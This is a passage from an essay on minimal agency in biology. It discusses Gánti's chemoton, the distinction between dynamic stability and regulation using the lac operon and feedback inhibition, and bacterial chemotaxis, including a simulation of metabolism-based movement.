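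Two kinds of control may not be enough. Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues list four. Besides kinetic and spatial control, they include energetic control, which couples reactions that need energy to reactions that release it, and variability control, which limits how much offspring differ from their parents. In *The Nature of Organization in Living Systems*, Márquez-Zacarías, Ortiz-Muñoz and Bingham (2025) also emphasise the active breaking down of the system's own components, which they distinguish from decay. Anything that builds large molecules seems to need energetic control. Variability control helps a lineage keep its improvements, but a minimal agent need not have a lineage. A cell that a chemist assembled and that never divided, for example, could do without variability control.

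### Gánti's chemoton

The chemical engineer Tibor Gánti devised the standard model of how several functions can work together. His chemoton is a hypothetical system with three subsystems, each of which makes more of itself using something that another provides.

| Subsystem | What it uses | What it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolic cycle | Nutrients | Two molecules of its starting compound from each one, building blocks for the template, unfinished membrane molecules and waste |
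| Template | Building blocks from the metabolic cycle | A copy of itself, plus one molecule of a by-product for each block it adds |
| Membrane | Unfinished membrane molecules and the template's by-product | More membrane |

The template is a chain molecule on which a matching chain can form. Copying it releases a by-product that an unfinished membrane molecule has to react with before it can join the membrane. If the template is 25 blocks long, each copying releases 25 by-product molecules, which can complete 25 membrane molecules. In this stoichiometric coupling, the amounts that the reactions make and use up determine how the subsystems depend on one another. If copying stalls, the membrane stops growing. Unfinished membrane molecules then pile up and slow the metabolic cycle, because its reactions are reversible.

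The coupling also explains how a chemoton could divide. Suppose a spherical chemoton grows until its contents and surface area have both doubled. A single sphere with twice the surface area would have about 2.8 times the original volume, so the doubled contents could not fill it. They would fill two spheres of the original size, which together have exactly twice the surface area and twice the volume.

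Today's cells have counterparts to all three subsystems. Pereto (2012) describes even a bacterium as a metabolic network and a replicating genome working together inside a lipid boundary, and notes that researchers have studied how these parts might have arisen before life, separately and together.

The chemoton doesn't fit the definition of closure neatly. In Gánti's basic scheme, no enzymes drive the metabolic cycle, and the compounds in the cycle keep reacting, so they don't seem to be constraints, which stay the same while they channel another process. But each turn of the cycle restores the starting compound and produces an extra molecule of it. The compound can therefore count as a constraint on the conversion of nutrients over a whole turn, by the reasoning that Montévil and Mossio apply to ATP. Moreno also treats a catalyst that brings about its own production as a constraint created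 within the system.

The template's contribution to maintenance is less clear. In a chemoton, membrane growth depends on copying, but only because Gánti designed the membrane to need the by-product. The simpler cycle that Barandiaran used to locate norms makes its own membrane without a template. A template becomes important once systems reproduce and pass on their differences, so the simplest agent may not need one. The simplest agent does need a part dedicated to adjusting the others, which the chemoton lacks.

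### Functional diversity and natural selection

Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo argue in *The problem of the emergence of functional diversity in prebiotic evolution* (2009) that natural selection, biologists' usual explanation for how organisms came to have parts with different functions, can't explain how functional variety first arose. Selection favours some variants over others because of what they do, so it needs a population whose members can already do different things. If there was a time before selection, as seems likely, the first functional variety must have had another source. They argue that this source was partly self-organisation and partly a kind of self-maintaining organisation in which the system itself produced a variety of constraints, including simple catalysts and compartments.

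Such an organisation would give selection much more to act on. A free-floating molecule that gets copied can improve by being copied faster or lasting longer, and perhaps in a few other ways. A short chain of amino acids inside a protocell could help to maintain the protocell by speeding up a reaction, letting a nutrient through the membrane or helping to capture energy. Protocells that survived longer would give rise to further variations, so organisation and selection would reinforce each other. Moreno quotes Cliff Hooker's version of this idea, in which selection may supply the thrust but "it is organization that provides the lift".

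That still leaves a gap between chemistry with no functions and protocells with several. Arnellos and Moreno (2012), in *How functional differentiation originated in prebiotic evolution*, try to explain the transition through a simpler kind of selection, in which some protocells merely last longer than others. They draw on laboratory experiments in which protocells compete. They then apply closure of constraints to a simple protocell whose internal reactions begin to make components of its membrane, which they take to be a minimal case of parts with different functions. Greater variety would come later, mainly as existing functional parts combined in new ways.

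Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno (2016), in *Reflections on the origin of life*, add that an innovation persists because it helps to maintain the individual in which it arose. Its advantage therefore makes sense only within the organisation it belongs to; a faster pump, for example, benefits only a system that has an inside.

On a strong reading of the argument, natural selection could not operate at all until there were systems with several functions. This seems too strong, and Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues accept that experimenters have evolved populations of RNA under artificial selection without such systems. On a weaker reading, selection among molecules of one kind can improve them but soon reaches a limit, and cannot build anything like a cell. This is more plausible, though experiments on such molecules could overturn it.

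Addy Pross, a chemist whom Moreno discusses, defends the opposite order, in which replicating molecules came first. As they grew longer, some sequences happened to catalyse useful reactions, and the replicators that benefited later acquired a metabolism. Moreno objects that a network of different catalysts working together is already an organisation and not just a population of competing replicators. That is true, but Pross could accept it and still say that the organisation arose from replicators. RNA gives his view some support, since the same type of molecule can perform two kinds of function, serving as a template and, when folded, as a catalyst.

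The view that organisation came first also has a gap. A network of reactions without reliable heredity loses its improvements when it breaks up, and Ruiz-Mirazo and colleagues acknowledge that such networks have little experimental support under prebiotic conditions. The order of events remains open. Rivas-Santisteban (2026) questions how adaptive evolution could have come before life, given that natural selection requires heredity.

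The order matters less for minimal agency than for the origin of life. Even if replicators came first and gradually built the earliest cells, it wouldn't follow that the replicators were agents. The historical argument weakens the assumption that copying must be the more basic of the two, but the case for several functions in an agent rests mainly on what it takes to hold a system together.

### Counting functions

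A critic could argue that the number of functions in a system depends on who is describing it. Montévil and Mossio themselves allow some regrouping. For example, a biologist may treat the many different proteins that help other proteins fold as a single constraint. Márquez-Zacarías and colleagues go further and hold that no level of description is preferred. In their formal theory, the basic entities can be molecules, cells or whole organisms, depending on the purpose of the study. The critic could then describe a whole cell as one thing with one function, keeping itself going, and a flame as several things that help one another, so the difference between them would lie only in the descriptions.

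The best reply is that two functions are distinct if they channel different processes and other parts of the system depend on them for different things. We can test this by disabling one at a time. If we poison the enzyme in the earlier diagram, the cell stops making lipids, but the membrane still holds things in for a while. If we puncture the membrane, the enzyme keeps working but drifts away. In the calculation above, poisoning the catalyst lowers its production, while puncturing the membrane raises its loss. If we treated the two as one part, we couldn't predict which change would follow which kind of damage.

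Describing a cell as a single constraint also fails to explain how the cell lasts. By definition, each constraint in a closed set depends on another constraint in the set, so a single constraint cannot be closed.

Splitting the flame's activity into several functions is harder to rule out, because a flame can vaporise wax without drawing in air. In an orbiting spacecraft, where hot gas doesn't rise, a candle can burn for a time with a small round flame, fed by oxygen that diffuses in. If separability were the only test, the flame would have at least two functions. But the rising gas appears with the heat and vanishes almost as soon as the heat stops, so it is not a structure that the burning builds and that then stays in place while it does its job. An enzyme, by contrast, outlasts a great many of the reactions it speeds up. Requiring a constraint to be made on one timescale and act on another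 excludes the flame, but where the line falls then depends on how much the timescales have to differ.

The number of functions a bacterium has depends partly on how we describe it. Montévil and Mossio concede that nobody has a complete list of the constraints in any organism, so they attribute closure to the largest closed set in the best description available. But an experimenter can show that the bacterium has more than one function by stopping one and watching another continue. Because this test applies to functions rather than molecules, a single molecule may pass it by doing two separable jobs. Von Kiedrowski's DNA strand fails because it guides two pieces together and speeds up their joining by the same act of binding, so neither can be stopped without stopping the other.

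## Offline regulation

A protocell whose catalysts and membrane maintain each other has at least two functions, but it may have no part whose job is to adjust the others. If its food runs low, it may still recover, because a change in one reaction alters all the rest. Bich and colleagues call this kind of recovery dynamic stability and distinguish it from regulation, which requires a separate part that deals with disturbances.

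Many biologists use "regulation" for both. In David Fell's textbook on metabolism, regulation occurs whenever a system keeps some variable constant while outside conditions fluctuate. Bich and colleagues object that such definitions describe an effect and leave out how the system produces it. A capped bottle of sparkling water nearly meets Fell's definition. If someone lets out some gas and closes the bottle again, more gas leaves the water and the pressure partly recovers. Chemists call this tendency Le Chatelier's principle, and it requires no flow of energy.

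### Recovery without a regulator

When a disturbance pushes a dynamically stable system away from its usual state, reactions across the whole network adjust to one another until the system returns to that state or settles into another steady state, with no single reaction responsible for the recovery.

When nutrients become scarce in Gánti's chemoton, the metabolic cycle slows, and because the template and the membrane both depend on its products, their growth slows roughly in step. Gánti therefore called the chemoton adaptable, and computer simulations of changes in its food supply support this. Bich and colleagues accept that it is stable but deny that it regulates itself, because all three subsystems contribute to the response on much the same timescale and what each does follows from the amounts that the others supply.

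The template is a possible exception. In Gánti's model, copying starts only once the building blocks pass a threshold concentration, which depends on the template's length. Gánti and Di Paolo both saw the beginnings of regulation here, because the template can lag behind the other two subsystems. Bich and colleagues reply that a lag only delays the coordination of the three cycles. They seem to be right about this model, since the wait still ends when the metabolism has made enough building blocks. In *Contrasting theories of life*, Cornish-Bowden and Cárdenas (2020) find that the chemoton, autopoiesis and several other leading theories of life all fail to take account of how metabolism is regulated.

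In *On the origin of systems*, Deamer (2009) suggested a possible first control system for a growing protocell. Small nutrient molecules enter through the membrane, and the protocell joins them into large ones. Growth slows as the small molecules are used up. But if the large molecules disturb the membrane and make it leakier, more nutrients get in and growth picks up again, which is positive feedback. The disturbed membrane might also take up new lipids faster, which would make it less leaky and slow the inflow, giving negative feedback.

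Deamer called this a primitive regulatory mechanism, while stressing that it was hypothetical. Bich and colleagues count it as dynamic stability. The molecules that alter the membrane are ordinary products of growth, and their effect rises and falls with their number. The protocell has no further component that detects a shortage and responds to it.

### Feedback with numbers

Cells also have a more refined kind of feedback. Some enzymes, called allosteric enzymes, have a second binding site away from the site where they do their chemical work. A molecule that binds to the second site changes the enzyme's shape and makes it work faster or slower. In allosteric feedback inhibition, the end product of the enzyme's pathway binds there and slows the enzyme down.

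The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let *N* be the amount of product. The pathway makes it at the rate *V*/(1 + *N*), where *V* is proportional to the supply of raw material, and the cell uses it up at the rate 2*N*. The amount stops changing when the two rates are equal:

$$\frac{V}{1+N} = 2N$$

If *V* is 12, *N* settles at 2, where the cell makes and uses 4 units per unit of time. If the supply doubles, raising *V* to 24, *N* settles at 3. Without feedback, production would be proportional to supply and *N* would double from 2 to 4, so the feedback halves the increase.

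Feedback also lets demand affect production. Suppose *V* stays at 12 but the cell starts to use the product twice as readily, at the rate 4*N*. The amount falls to about 1.3, which frees some of the enzyme, and production rises from 4 to about 5.2. Without feedback, production would stay at 4 however much the cell used. The form *V*/(1 + *N*) is a simplification. *Optimal programs of pathway control* (2015) uses a fuller equation for a pathway whose product inhibits its first enzyme, and that equation reduces to this one when raw material is scarce.

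Feedback inhibition can make a metabolism considerably more robust. In a model in *Understanding Regulation of Metabolism through Feasibility Analysis* (2012), strong inhibition by the end product enlarged the range of workable states two and a half times. A state was workable if it kept concentrations steady and delivered enough product. Bich and colleagues nevertheless class feedback inhibition as a sophisticated form of dynamic stability. They call it a borderline case, and it is the hardest test of their distinction between dynamic stability and regulation.

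### Five requirements

Bich and colleagues set out five requirements for regulation:

1. The system makes the regulator itself.
2. The regulator is dynamically decoupled from what it regulates. It works on its own timescale, and its activity does not follow from how fast the system makes it.
3. A specific change inside or outside the system sets the regulator off, and a change in the regulator's own concentration does not.
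4. The regulator shifts the system from one way of working to another that is available to it.
5. The new way of working copes with the change that set the regulator off.

The regulator is "offline" in the sense that it is not part of the chain of production and consumption it controls. It still depends on that chain for materials and energy, so a starving cell will eventually lose its regulators too.

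Decoupling is the least familiar of the five. Bich and colleagues explain it with an idea from James Griesemer and Eörs Szathmáry, who compared the composition of a chain molecule with its sequence. A chain of two A units and two B units can be arranged in six orders, all of which use the same materials. The supply of units limits how many chains the system can build but doesn't determine their order. If the order determines what a chain can bind to, the supply doesn't determine what the chain does either. Griesemer and Szathmáry call such a property stoichiometrically free.

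A second illustration, also with invented numbers, shows how a regulator can become more active while its amount stays the same. A cell contains 100 molecules of a regulatory protein, and each is active only while it holds a signal molecule. When the concentration of the signal is *s*, the active fraction is

$$\frac{s}{s+K}$$

where *K* is the concentration at which half the molecules are active. If *s* is *K*/9, ten of the hundred are active. If *s* rises to 9*K*, ninety are. The cell has made no new molecules. To get ninety active ones at the lower signal level, it would have needed 900 in all.

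Enzymes and membranes exert kinetic and spatial control, which Bich and colleagues call first-order control. A regulator changes how constraints like these work, which they call second-order control. Its function is to adjust other parts when conditions change, and the constitutive organisation could run without it for as long as conditions stayed suitable.

### The lac operon

The standard example comes from the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which can live on several sugars. François Jacob and Jacques Monod worked out in 1961 how it controls the use of lactose, the sugar in milk. The genes for three proteins involved in using lactose belong to the lac operon, a group of genes that the cell switches on and off together. To make these proteins, the cell must first copy the genes into RNA.

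Two other proteins control the copying. The lac repressor sits on the DNA next to the genes and blocks the enzyme that copies them. When lactose is available, a molecule that the cell makes from it binds to the repressor, which changes shape and comes off the DNA. The second protein, CAP, helps the copying enzyme to start. CAP works only while it holds a small molecule called cAMP, which builds up in the cell when glucose is lacking. Together, the two proteins allow the genes to be fully active in only one of four situations:

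| Glucose | Lactose | Repressor | CAP | Lactose genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Absent | Blocks copying | Inactive | Off |
| Present | Present | Comes off the DNA | Inactive | Nearly off |
| Absent | Absent | Blocks copying | Active | Off |
| Absent | Present | Comes off the DNA | Active | On |

The cell makes all the components itself, since it copies the DNA and builds both proteins. Bich and colleagues add that a regulator early in evolution might have used a molecule from the surroundings, as long as the system itself assembled the mechanism.

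They judge the operon to be decoupled because its controls depend on the shapes of molecules, not on changes in their number. A cell contains only about four copies of the repressor, and this number stays roughly constant. Making these copies barely changes the cell's stock of amino acids or energy, yet they determine whether the cell makes thousands of copies of other proteins.

The trigger is the arrival of lactose or the loss of glucose. A molecule binds to the repressor and causes it to come off the DNA, so the cell does not have to destroy any repressors first.

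Regulation switches *E. coli* between two ways of feeding. When glucose and lactose are both present, the cell uses glucose, the more efficient fuel, and it changes to lactose when the glucose runs out. It can change back later. Bich and colleagues don't require a regulator's effect to be reversible, because embryonic cells often can't return to their earlier state once they have specialised.

Finally, the new way of feeding suits the new conditions, since the cell starts making the proteins for using lactose when lactose is the available food. If lactose instead switched on the genes for digesting a different sugar in some mutant, the switch might still meet the other four requirements, but the mutant would waste its materials and starve. Meeting this requirement makes the regulator functional rather than merely elaborate.

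Barandiaran and colleagues object that a dedicated regulator might impose a fixed norm on an agent regardless of the agent's state. The operon shows that a regulator can be separate from the metabolism and still be sensitive to it. The switch responds to the cell's own state as well as to the lactose outside, because the level of cAMP depends on the cell's supply of glucose.

### Why feedback inhibition does not count

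The enzyme in the feedback illustration seems to do just what the regulatory protein does in the other one. Suppose the cell has 100 copies of that enzyme. About 33 are free to work when *N* is 2, but only 25 when *N* is 3. The cell has neither made nor destroyed any copies, so only the enzyme's state has changed. If that were enough for regulation, feedback inhibition would count as regulation.

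Bich and colleagues give three reasons why a feedback loop in which a product inhibits an enzyme doesn't count as regulation. First, everything in the loop depends directly on everything else, since the amount of product depends on the enzyme's activity and the enzyme's activity depends on the amount of product. Second, the loop contains only one control. The product binds to the enzyme, and the two together form a less effective constraint on the same reaction, so the product doesn't control the enzyme in the way that the enzyme controls the reaction. Third, inhibiting one enzyme seldom moves the whole cell into a different way of working.

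The evidence for this last reason is good. Cornish-Bowden (2017), in *Abstracts from the 3rd Conference on Aneuploidy and Cancer*, explains that all the enzymes in a pathway share control over the flow through it, so a large change in the amount of any one usually has little effect. People who carry one faulty copy of the gene behind phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder of metabolism, have half the normal amount of the enzyme but no symptoms. Engineers have often failed to increase the yield of a product by adding more of the enzyme they thought was limiting it. But this makes the difference between inhibition and regulation one of degree, since, as Bich and colleagues acknowledge, a cell might well shift to a new regime if many of its enzymes were inhibited at once.

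The argument from coupling would exclude too much. The proteins of the lac operon bring in lactose and break it down, so they affect the level of the signal that switches on their own genes. One of these proteins also makes the molecule that binds to the repressor, so the operon is part of a loop too. Bich and colleagues say in a note that the concentration of metabolites must not be the direct input to a regulator, because regulation would then collapse into dynamic stability. Read strictly, this condition would rule out the operon, because the repressor responds to the concentration of a metabolite made from lactose.

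The claim that feedback inhibition contains only one control is more persuasive. The lac repressor acts only on the production of the proteins that digest lactose. A cell without it would still live and use lactose, but would make those proteins even when it didn't need them. But a cell that lost the inhibited enzyme would also lose the enzyme's product. We can therefore separate the repressor from the process it regulates in a way we can't separate the enzyme from its reaction.

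Muscle cells store glucose as glycogen through a pathway that is subject to both first-order stability and regulation. In *Glycemia Regulation*, Bich, Mossio and Soto (2020) class the slowing of this pathway by a build-up of glycogen as first-order stability. They class the action of the hormone insulin on glycogen synthase, the enzyme that makes glycogen, as regulation. Insulin is neither an ingredient nor a product of the pathway, and it comes from another organ that responds to a rise in blood sugar.

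Allosteric enzymes make this separation less clear. Such an enzyme has one site for catalysis and another for the inhibitor, and damage to the inhibitor site could leave catalysis working. If two functions are separate when one can stop while the other continues, the enzyme has two functions, and its inhibitor site could be called a very small regulator attached to the thing it regulates. Bich and colleagues can answer that a site is not a subsystem, since the cell doesn't make it separately and it acts on only one molecule. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how large something must be to count as a separate part.

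The choice affects which systems could be minimal agents. A protocell whose enzyme has a built-in inhibitory site would have no regulator, whereas one with a small separate protein that blocked the same enzyme under the same conditions might have one. If the two protocells always behaved alike, it would be odd to call only one of them an agent. The difference matters when the separate protein can do something the built-in site cannot, such as acting on several enzymes together.

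### How much decoupling is enough

The number of active regulators in the second illustration is the total number, *T*, multiplied by the active fraction:

$$A = T\,\frac{s}{s+K}$$

If the cell made twice as many regulators, twice as many would be active at any given level of the signal, so the regulator's activity can't be independent of its amount. In the operon, too, a daughter cell that inherited no repressors could switch on its lactose genes without lactose. Bich and colleagues themselves add the proviso that the regulatory proteins must be present and ready to work.

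They need the weaker claim that changes in the regulator's activity are not usually caused by changes in its amount. In the illustration, the signal changes *A* ninefold. If *T* drifts between 90 and 110 as the cell makes and loses regulators, this alone changes *A* by a factor of about 1.2, much less than the signal does. If *T* drifted between 50 and 200, the factor would be four, and production would influence the regulator's activity nearly half as strongly as the signal does. There is no threshold between these cases, so decoupling in this sense comes in degrees.

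Some accepted cases of regulation also fit poorly with a literal reading of the five requirements. After a meal, the rising concentration of insulin in the blood makes muscle cells take up more glucose. Insulin is part of the regulator, so a change in the concentration of one of the regulator's components seems to do the regulating. *Glycemia Regulation* explains that cells in the pancreas make insulin in advance and store it in small sacs. When blood sugar rises, these cells break down more glucose for energy. In response, certain channels in their membranes close, others open, and the sacs release their insulin. The trigger acts on the channels, and the release doesn't have to wait for the cells to make more insulin.

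The three authors also reduce the requirements to two looser ones. Some constraints must modulate other constraints, and some must start to do something different when a particular condition changes. They describe decoupling as an asymmetry between regulator and regulated, in that what activates the regulator differs from what the regulated constraint acts on. This version fits insulin better, but it no longer provides a precise measure of independence. It still excludes the plain feedback loop, because nothing in the loop modulates another constraint.

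A similar difficulty arises with *Vibrio fischeri*, a bacterium that lives in the light organs of some fish and squid. *Regulation in ecological systems* (Leite, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) treats its glow as a clear case of regulation within each cell. The bacteria release a small molecule that passes freely through their membranes. In open water it drifts away, but in a crowded light organ it accumulates until it switches on the genes for light. Whether this meets the third requirement depends on where one draws the regulator's boundary. If the molecule is part of the regulator, then a rise in the regulator's own concentration triggers it, which violates the requirement. The paper avoids this problem by treating the molecule as a signal from the surroundings, which seems fair, since it accumulates because the cells are crowded together and not because each cell makes more of it.

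The requirements exclude a good deal. Leite and colleagues searched fourteen review articles and two textbooks in ecology for anything like a dedicated regulator of an ecosystem, and found none. Ecologists commonly say that predators and food shortages regulate an animal's numbers. As the animals multiply, food runs short and predation may increase, and both bring the numbers down. But the predators and the food supply are parts of the same food web they are supposed to regulate, so this is dynamic stability rather than regulation.

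They suggest that an ecosystem might have a regulatory subsystem spread over several organisms. When insects chew certain plants, the plants release vapours that attract the insects' predators. The subsystem might consist of the parts of the plant that detect damage and release the vapours, together with the parts of the predator that detect them. To allow for this, they tentatively propose loosening the decoupling requirement so that a system need not reserve any of its material permanently for regulation. They leave the detailed analysis to later work. The difficulty is that predators detect smells in order to eat, whether or not their hunting helps to maintain the ecosystem.

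These cases suggest that a regulator's activity can be more or less independent of its production. Whether a system has a part that acts only on other constraints is closer to a yes-or-no question, although the answer can depend on how finely we divide the system. A simple system near the border might therefore have no definite status, even if we knew everything about its chemistry.

### The limits of a distributed network

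Bich and colleagues argue that dynamic stability has limits. They draw on Wayne Christensen, who observed that a network without specialised controllers can respond as a whole only after a change has spread through many local interactions. This takes longer in larger networks. If a change has to pass through twenty reactions in turn, and each needs ten seconds to settle, the last one settles more than three minutes after the disturbance. A regulator can shorten this delay by acting directly on the parts that need to change.

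However, a dedicated regulator may be faster or slower than the network it belongs to, so speed is not the best basis for the argument. The lac operon is slow because the cell has to copy genes and build proteins before it can use the new sugar, whereas an inhibitor affects an enzyme almost as soon as it binds. Regulators that alter existing proteins, like the ones that control a bacterium's swimming, are much quicker than the lac operon.

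The argument is stronger when applied to the number of different responses a system can make. A cell has neither the room nor the energy to make every protein it has genes for at once, so it has to make only some of them. In a network without regulators, the same couplings have to produce the right result in every situation. A change that improved the response to lactose might spoil the response to something else, because each reaction affects many others. A repressor links one signal to one group of genes, so evolution can modify it, or add another for a different sugar, while changing little in the rest of the metabolism.

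There is evidence that *E. coli* turns nutrients into new cell material with close to the greatest possible efficiency. *Achieving Optimal Growth through Product Feedback Inhibition in Metabolism* (Goyal, Yuan and colleagues, 2010) models several pieces of metabolism, including a simple pathway, a cycle and a case with two different nutrients, and proposes that inhibition by products could be enough to produce this efficiency. This counts against the idea that distributed networks work badly. However, the result depends on having the appropriate feedback connections in place, so it doesn't show that one network could rearrange itself to suit very different conditions.

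Blood sugar shows what such a network can and cannot do. The balance between storing and releasing glucose evens out small rises and falls without hormones. According to *Glycemia Regulation*, this balance cannot compensate for a large meal or sudden exercise, when the hormones insulin and glucagon have to adjust several organs together. These hormones are themselves regulated, since insulin inhibits the cells that release glucagon and the nervous system influences both. Bich and colleagues think that being able to add further levels of regulation allowed organisms to become much more complex than any network held together by direct couplings.

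They don't say how large a network must be before it reaches its limit. The argument explains why a bacterium or a mammal has regulators, but a very small system might have so few reactions that it could manage without them. A different argument is therefore needed to show that the simplest possible agent requires regulation.

### Responding and merely changing

A better reason is that disturbances lead to responses differently in a chemoton and in the lac operon. When nutrients run low in a chemoton, the metabolic cycle slows because it has less to work with, and every later change follows from that shortage, so the response is the disturbance spreading through the system. When lactose is present, the lac operon's genes switch on because a molecule fits the repressor, and the molecule's value as food plays no part.

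Biologists often use this fact in the laboratory by adding IPTG, a synthetic molecule that binds to the repressor just as the natural one does. The cell cannot digest IPTG, but it still switches on its lactose genes and spends energy on proteins that bring it no benefit. The link between signal and response therefore comes from how the cell is built, and the cell can respond wrongly. This matters for agency because the normativity condition requires that an agent be able to fail. An allosteric enzyme can also respond to a molecule that resembles its usual inhibitor, so even here the enzyme is somewhat like a regulator.

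Regulation alone does not make a system an agent, since a system might regulate only its internal chemistry. Bich and colleagues use the term "adaptive agency" for cases where a regulator controls functions that deal with the environment, such as movement. The lac operon controls digestion, which seems internal, but one of the three proteins it encodes is a membrane transporter that brings lactose in. By making more of this transporter, the cell changes how easily lactose enters. It therefore changes a condition of its exchange with the environment, which satisfies the requirement of interactional asymmetry.

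If so, a bacterium that never moved could still act in a small way, by letting in a food it had previously kept out. This is much more than passive osmosis, though calling it action may sound generous. A swimming bacterium goes further, because it changes where it is as well as what it takes from its surroundings.

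## Bacterial movement as the test case

*E. coli* swims with long filaments called flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. Biologists have studied its movement towards or away from chemicals, called chemotaxis, so thoroughly that they can sum up many of its properties as engineering principles (Micali and Endres, 2015, *Bacterial chemotaxis*). Autonomy theorists use chemotaxis as a standard example of agency, but they disagree about which feature of it matters.

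### How the cell steers

When the motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella push the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When they turn clockwise, the cell tumbles and ends up facing a more or less random direction. The cell is too light to coast through water. According to the University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis*, it would travel less than an ångström, which is less than the width of most atoms, if its motors stopped. Collisions with molecules also knock it off course as it swims, so it cannot hold a heading for long.

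A chain of proteins connects the food outside to the motors:

1. Receptors in the membrane bind chemicals from the surroundings. *E. coli* has five types of receptor and responds to about fifty attractants and repellents.
2. CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors, passes phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY. CheA works more slowly when an attractant binds to the receptors and faster when the attractant comes off.
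3. Without a phosphate group, CheY tends to stay on the receptor complex. With one, it binds less readily to the receptors and more readily to FliM, a protein in the motor's switch.
4. CheY on the switch makes the motor turn clockwise, and the cell tumbles. Another enzyme keeps removing the phosphate groups, so the signal soon fades unless CheA renews it.

The cell responds to whether the amount of food is rising or falling because its receptors also adjust their sensitivity. Without this adjustment, it would respond to the amount itself. When an attractant has been bound for a while, an enzyme attaches small chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors, which returns CheA to its usual activity. Another enzyme removes the tags when the attractant becomes scarcer. Tagging is slower than binding, so the tags reflect the concentration a few seconds ago, while binding reflects the current concentration.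 CheA's activity depends on the difference between the two. Cells in weak and strong broth therefore tumble about equally often, as long as the concentration is steady.

The cell thus makes its comparison over time rather than across space. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it has no access to its own position. We see a bacterium climbing a gradient, but the bacterium senses only rises and falls in one quantity, which vary with the rotation of its own flagella.

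### Regulator and regulated

Bich and colleagues identify the receptors and signalling proteins together as the regulator, and the motors as what it regulates. The signal passes through several steps, but they count only one regulatory action, that of the whole pathway on the motors. Metabolism builds all these proteins and supplies their energy, but the cell can tumble without making more CheY because the CheY already there only has to change what it binds to. The pathway meets their five requirements for regulation, and since it controls how the cell deals with its environment, they call the result adaptive agency.

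They group the flagella with the metabolism, as part of what the cell regulates. This is slightly awkward, because a cell in well-stirred broth could live without swimming, but not without its enzymes or its membrane. Still, the regulator and the motor are clearly separate. A mutant without CheY can still swim, but it hardly ever tumbles because the regulation has stopped.

### Does the state of the metabolism matter?

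In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler investigated whether *E. coli* swims towards a chemical because of its effect on the cell's metabolism or only because of its effect on the receptors. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) list his findings in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*. Some chemicals that the cells digested readily did not attract them, while some that they could not digest did. Attractants still worked when another food was present. Attractants with similar structures competed with each other, but dissimilar ones did not, which suggested that similar ones shared receptors. Some mutants could digest a chemical but no longer swam towards it. Adler concluded that metabolising a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for a bacterium to be attracted to it.

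Bich and colleagues value the pathway for this independence. They say the independence is well established in most of the cases studied, and use it to show that the regulator is decoupled from what it regulates.

Barandiaran and colleagues had chosen a different bacterium as their clear case of an agent, one whose chemotaxis depends on its metabolism. They argued that it meets the normativity condition because its swimming is directly linked to its self-maintenance. Adler's *E. coli* lacks this link. It could gather around a chemical it cannot use, and running short of energy would not change what it swam towards.

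Egbert and colleagues distinguish three arrangements:

| Type of chemotaxis | Is there a dedicated sensing pathway? | Does the current state of the metabolism affect swimming? |
|---|---|---|
| Metabolism-independent | Yes | No |
| Metabolism-dependent | Yes | Yes, through the pathway |
| Metabolism-based | No | Yes, directly |

Metabolism-dependent chemotaxis can satisfy both accounts. Barandiaran and colleagues describe a bacterium with a specialised subsystem for sensing and moving, which its metabolism also modulates, and Bich and colleagues allow changes inside the cell to trigger a regulator. The accounts disagree about the other two types. Metabolism-independent chemotaxis is a model case of regulation, but it responds to the cell's needs only because evolution has matched the receptors to useful chemicals. Metabolism-based chemotaxis has no separate regulator, although it responds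 to those needs as they arise.

### A simulated bacterium without sensors

Egbert and colleagues wanted to know how much a bacterium could do if its metabolism controlled its movement directly. They reduced each simulated bacterium's metabolism to one self-sustaining reaction, in which a catalyst uses a raw material and an energy source to make more of itself and some waste. The catalyst also breaks down at a steady rate, so the metabolism stops if either resource is missing for long.

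One hundred of these bacteria started evenly spaced in a walled square, 200 units on each side. Their internal chemicals began at concentrations of 0.05. The concentration of food outside reached 1.0 at the centre of a patch and fell with distance, and the bacteria did not use up this food. At every time step, each bacterium either moved forward or tumbled on the spot, with a chance of tumbling proportional to the concentration of its catalyst. The bacteria had no receptors or signalling proteins.

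This rule keeps the bacteria near food. Suppose a poorly fed bacterium tumbles on 1 step in 100 and a well-fed one on 90 steps in 100. Over 1,000 steps, the first moves forward about 990 times and changes direction only about ten times, so it covers a lot of ground. The second moves forward about 100 times and tumbles about 900 times, so it goes almost nowhere. A hungry bacterium therefore wanders at random until it reaches a place where it can feed, and then stays there. Egbert and colleagues call this strategy "selective stopping". A bacterium using it may settle in an adequate place when there is a better one nearby, because it doesn't head towards richer food as *E. coli* usually does.

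The simulated bacteria gathered around the food, and they also responded to how chemicals affected their metabolism. When a second food was available everywhere at a concentration of 0.5, they no longer gathered around the first, because they could already feed where they were. In another experiment, they gathered around two foods in separate corners of the square until the researchers added a chemical that prevented the bacteria from using one of the foods. They then left that food's corner but stayed in the other. They also moved away from a poison that interfered with their metabolism, although they had no sensor for it.

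Whether a food attracted the bacteria also depended on their past. One food was useless to them without a second substance, which was present only in a strip on the far side of the square. Bacteria that had wandered through the strip and taken up the substance later gathered around the food, while the rest did not.

In the last experiment, the researchers varied the raw material along one side of the square and the energy source along the other, and added a patch of poison. Across fifty trials, 5,000 bacteria ended up clustered where the three together let the metabolism run well, rather than where either resource was most abundant. Egbert and colleagues see this as an advantage over relying on receptors. They imagine two chemicals that are each poisonous alone but nourishing together. A bacterium guided by its metabolism would approach the mixture and avoid either chemical alone, whereas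 one that relied on receptors would need to evolve special machinery to do so.

The simulation leaves out much of what an agent would need. Movement uses no energy, and the bacterium does not make its own membrane or means of moving, which the researchers supplied. They also chose the reaction constants by hand to produce the behaviour they wanted to study, and said that the behaviour's robustness to other values still needed testing.

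They also acknowledge that the catalyst need not make more of itself for the bacteria to find food. A simpler reaction whose product also caused tumbling would produce much the same behaviour. Some oil droplets follow chemical gradients too. So we can't tell from a bacterium's track alone whether it maintains itself, and have to look inside it. The model does establish that useful movement, sensitive to the state of the metabolism, doesn't require a dedicated regulator.

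### Evidence from living bacteria

Some of Adler's evidence has not held up. He found that *E. coli* digests glycerol but does not swim towards it. Igor Zhulin and colleagues later saw it swim towards glycerol at similar concentrations. Egbert and colleagues report similar evidence for two other foods, proline and succinate, and for oxygen, which attracts *E. coli* only if the cell can use it in its metabolism.

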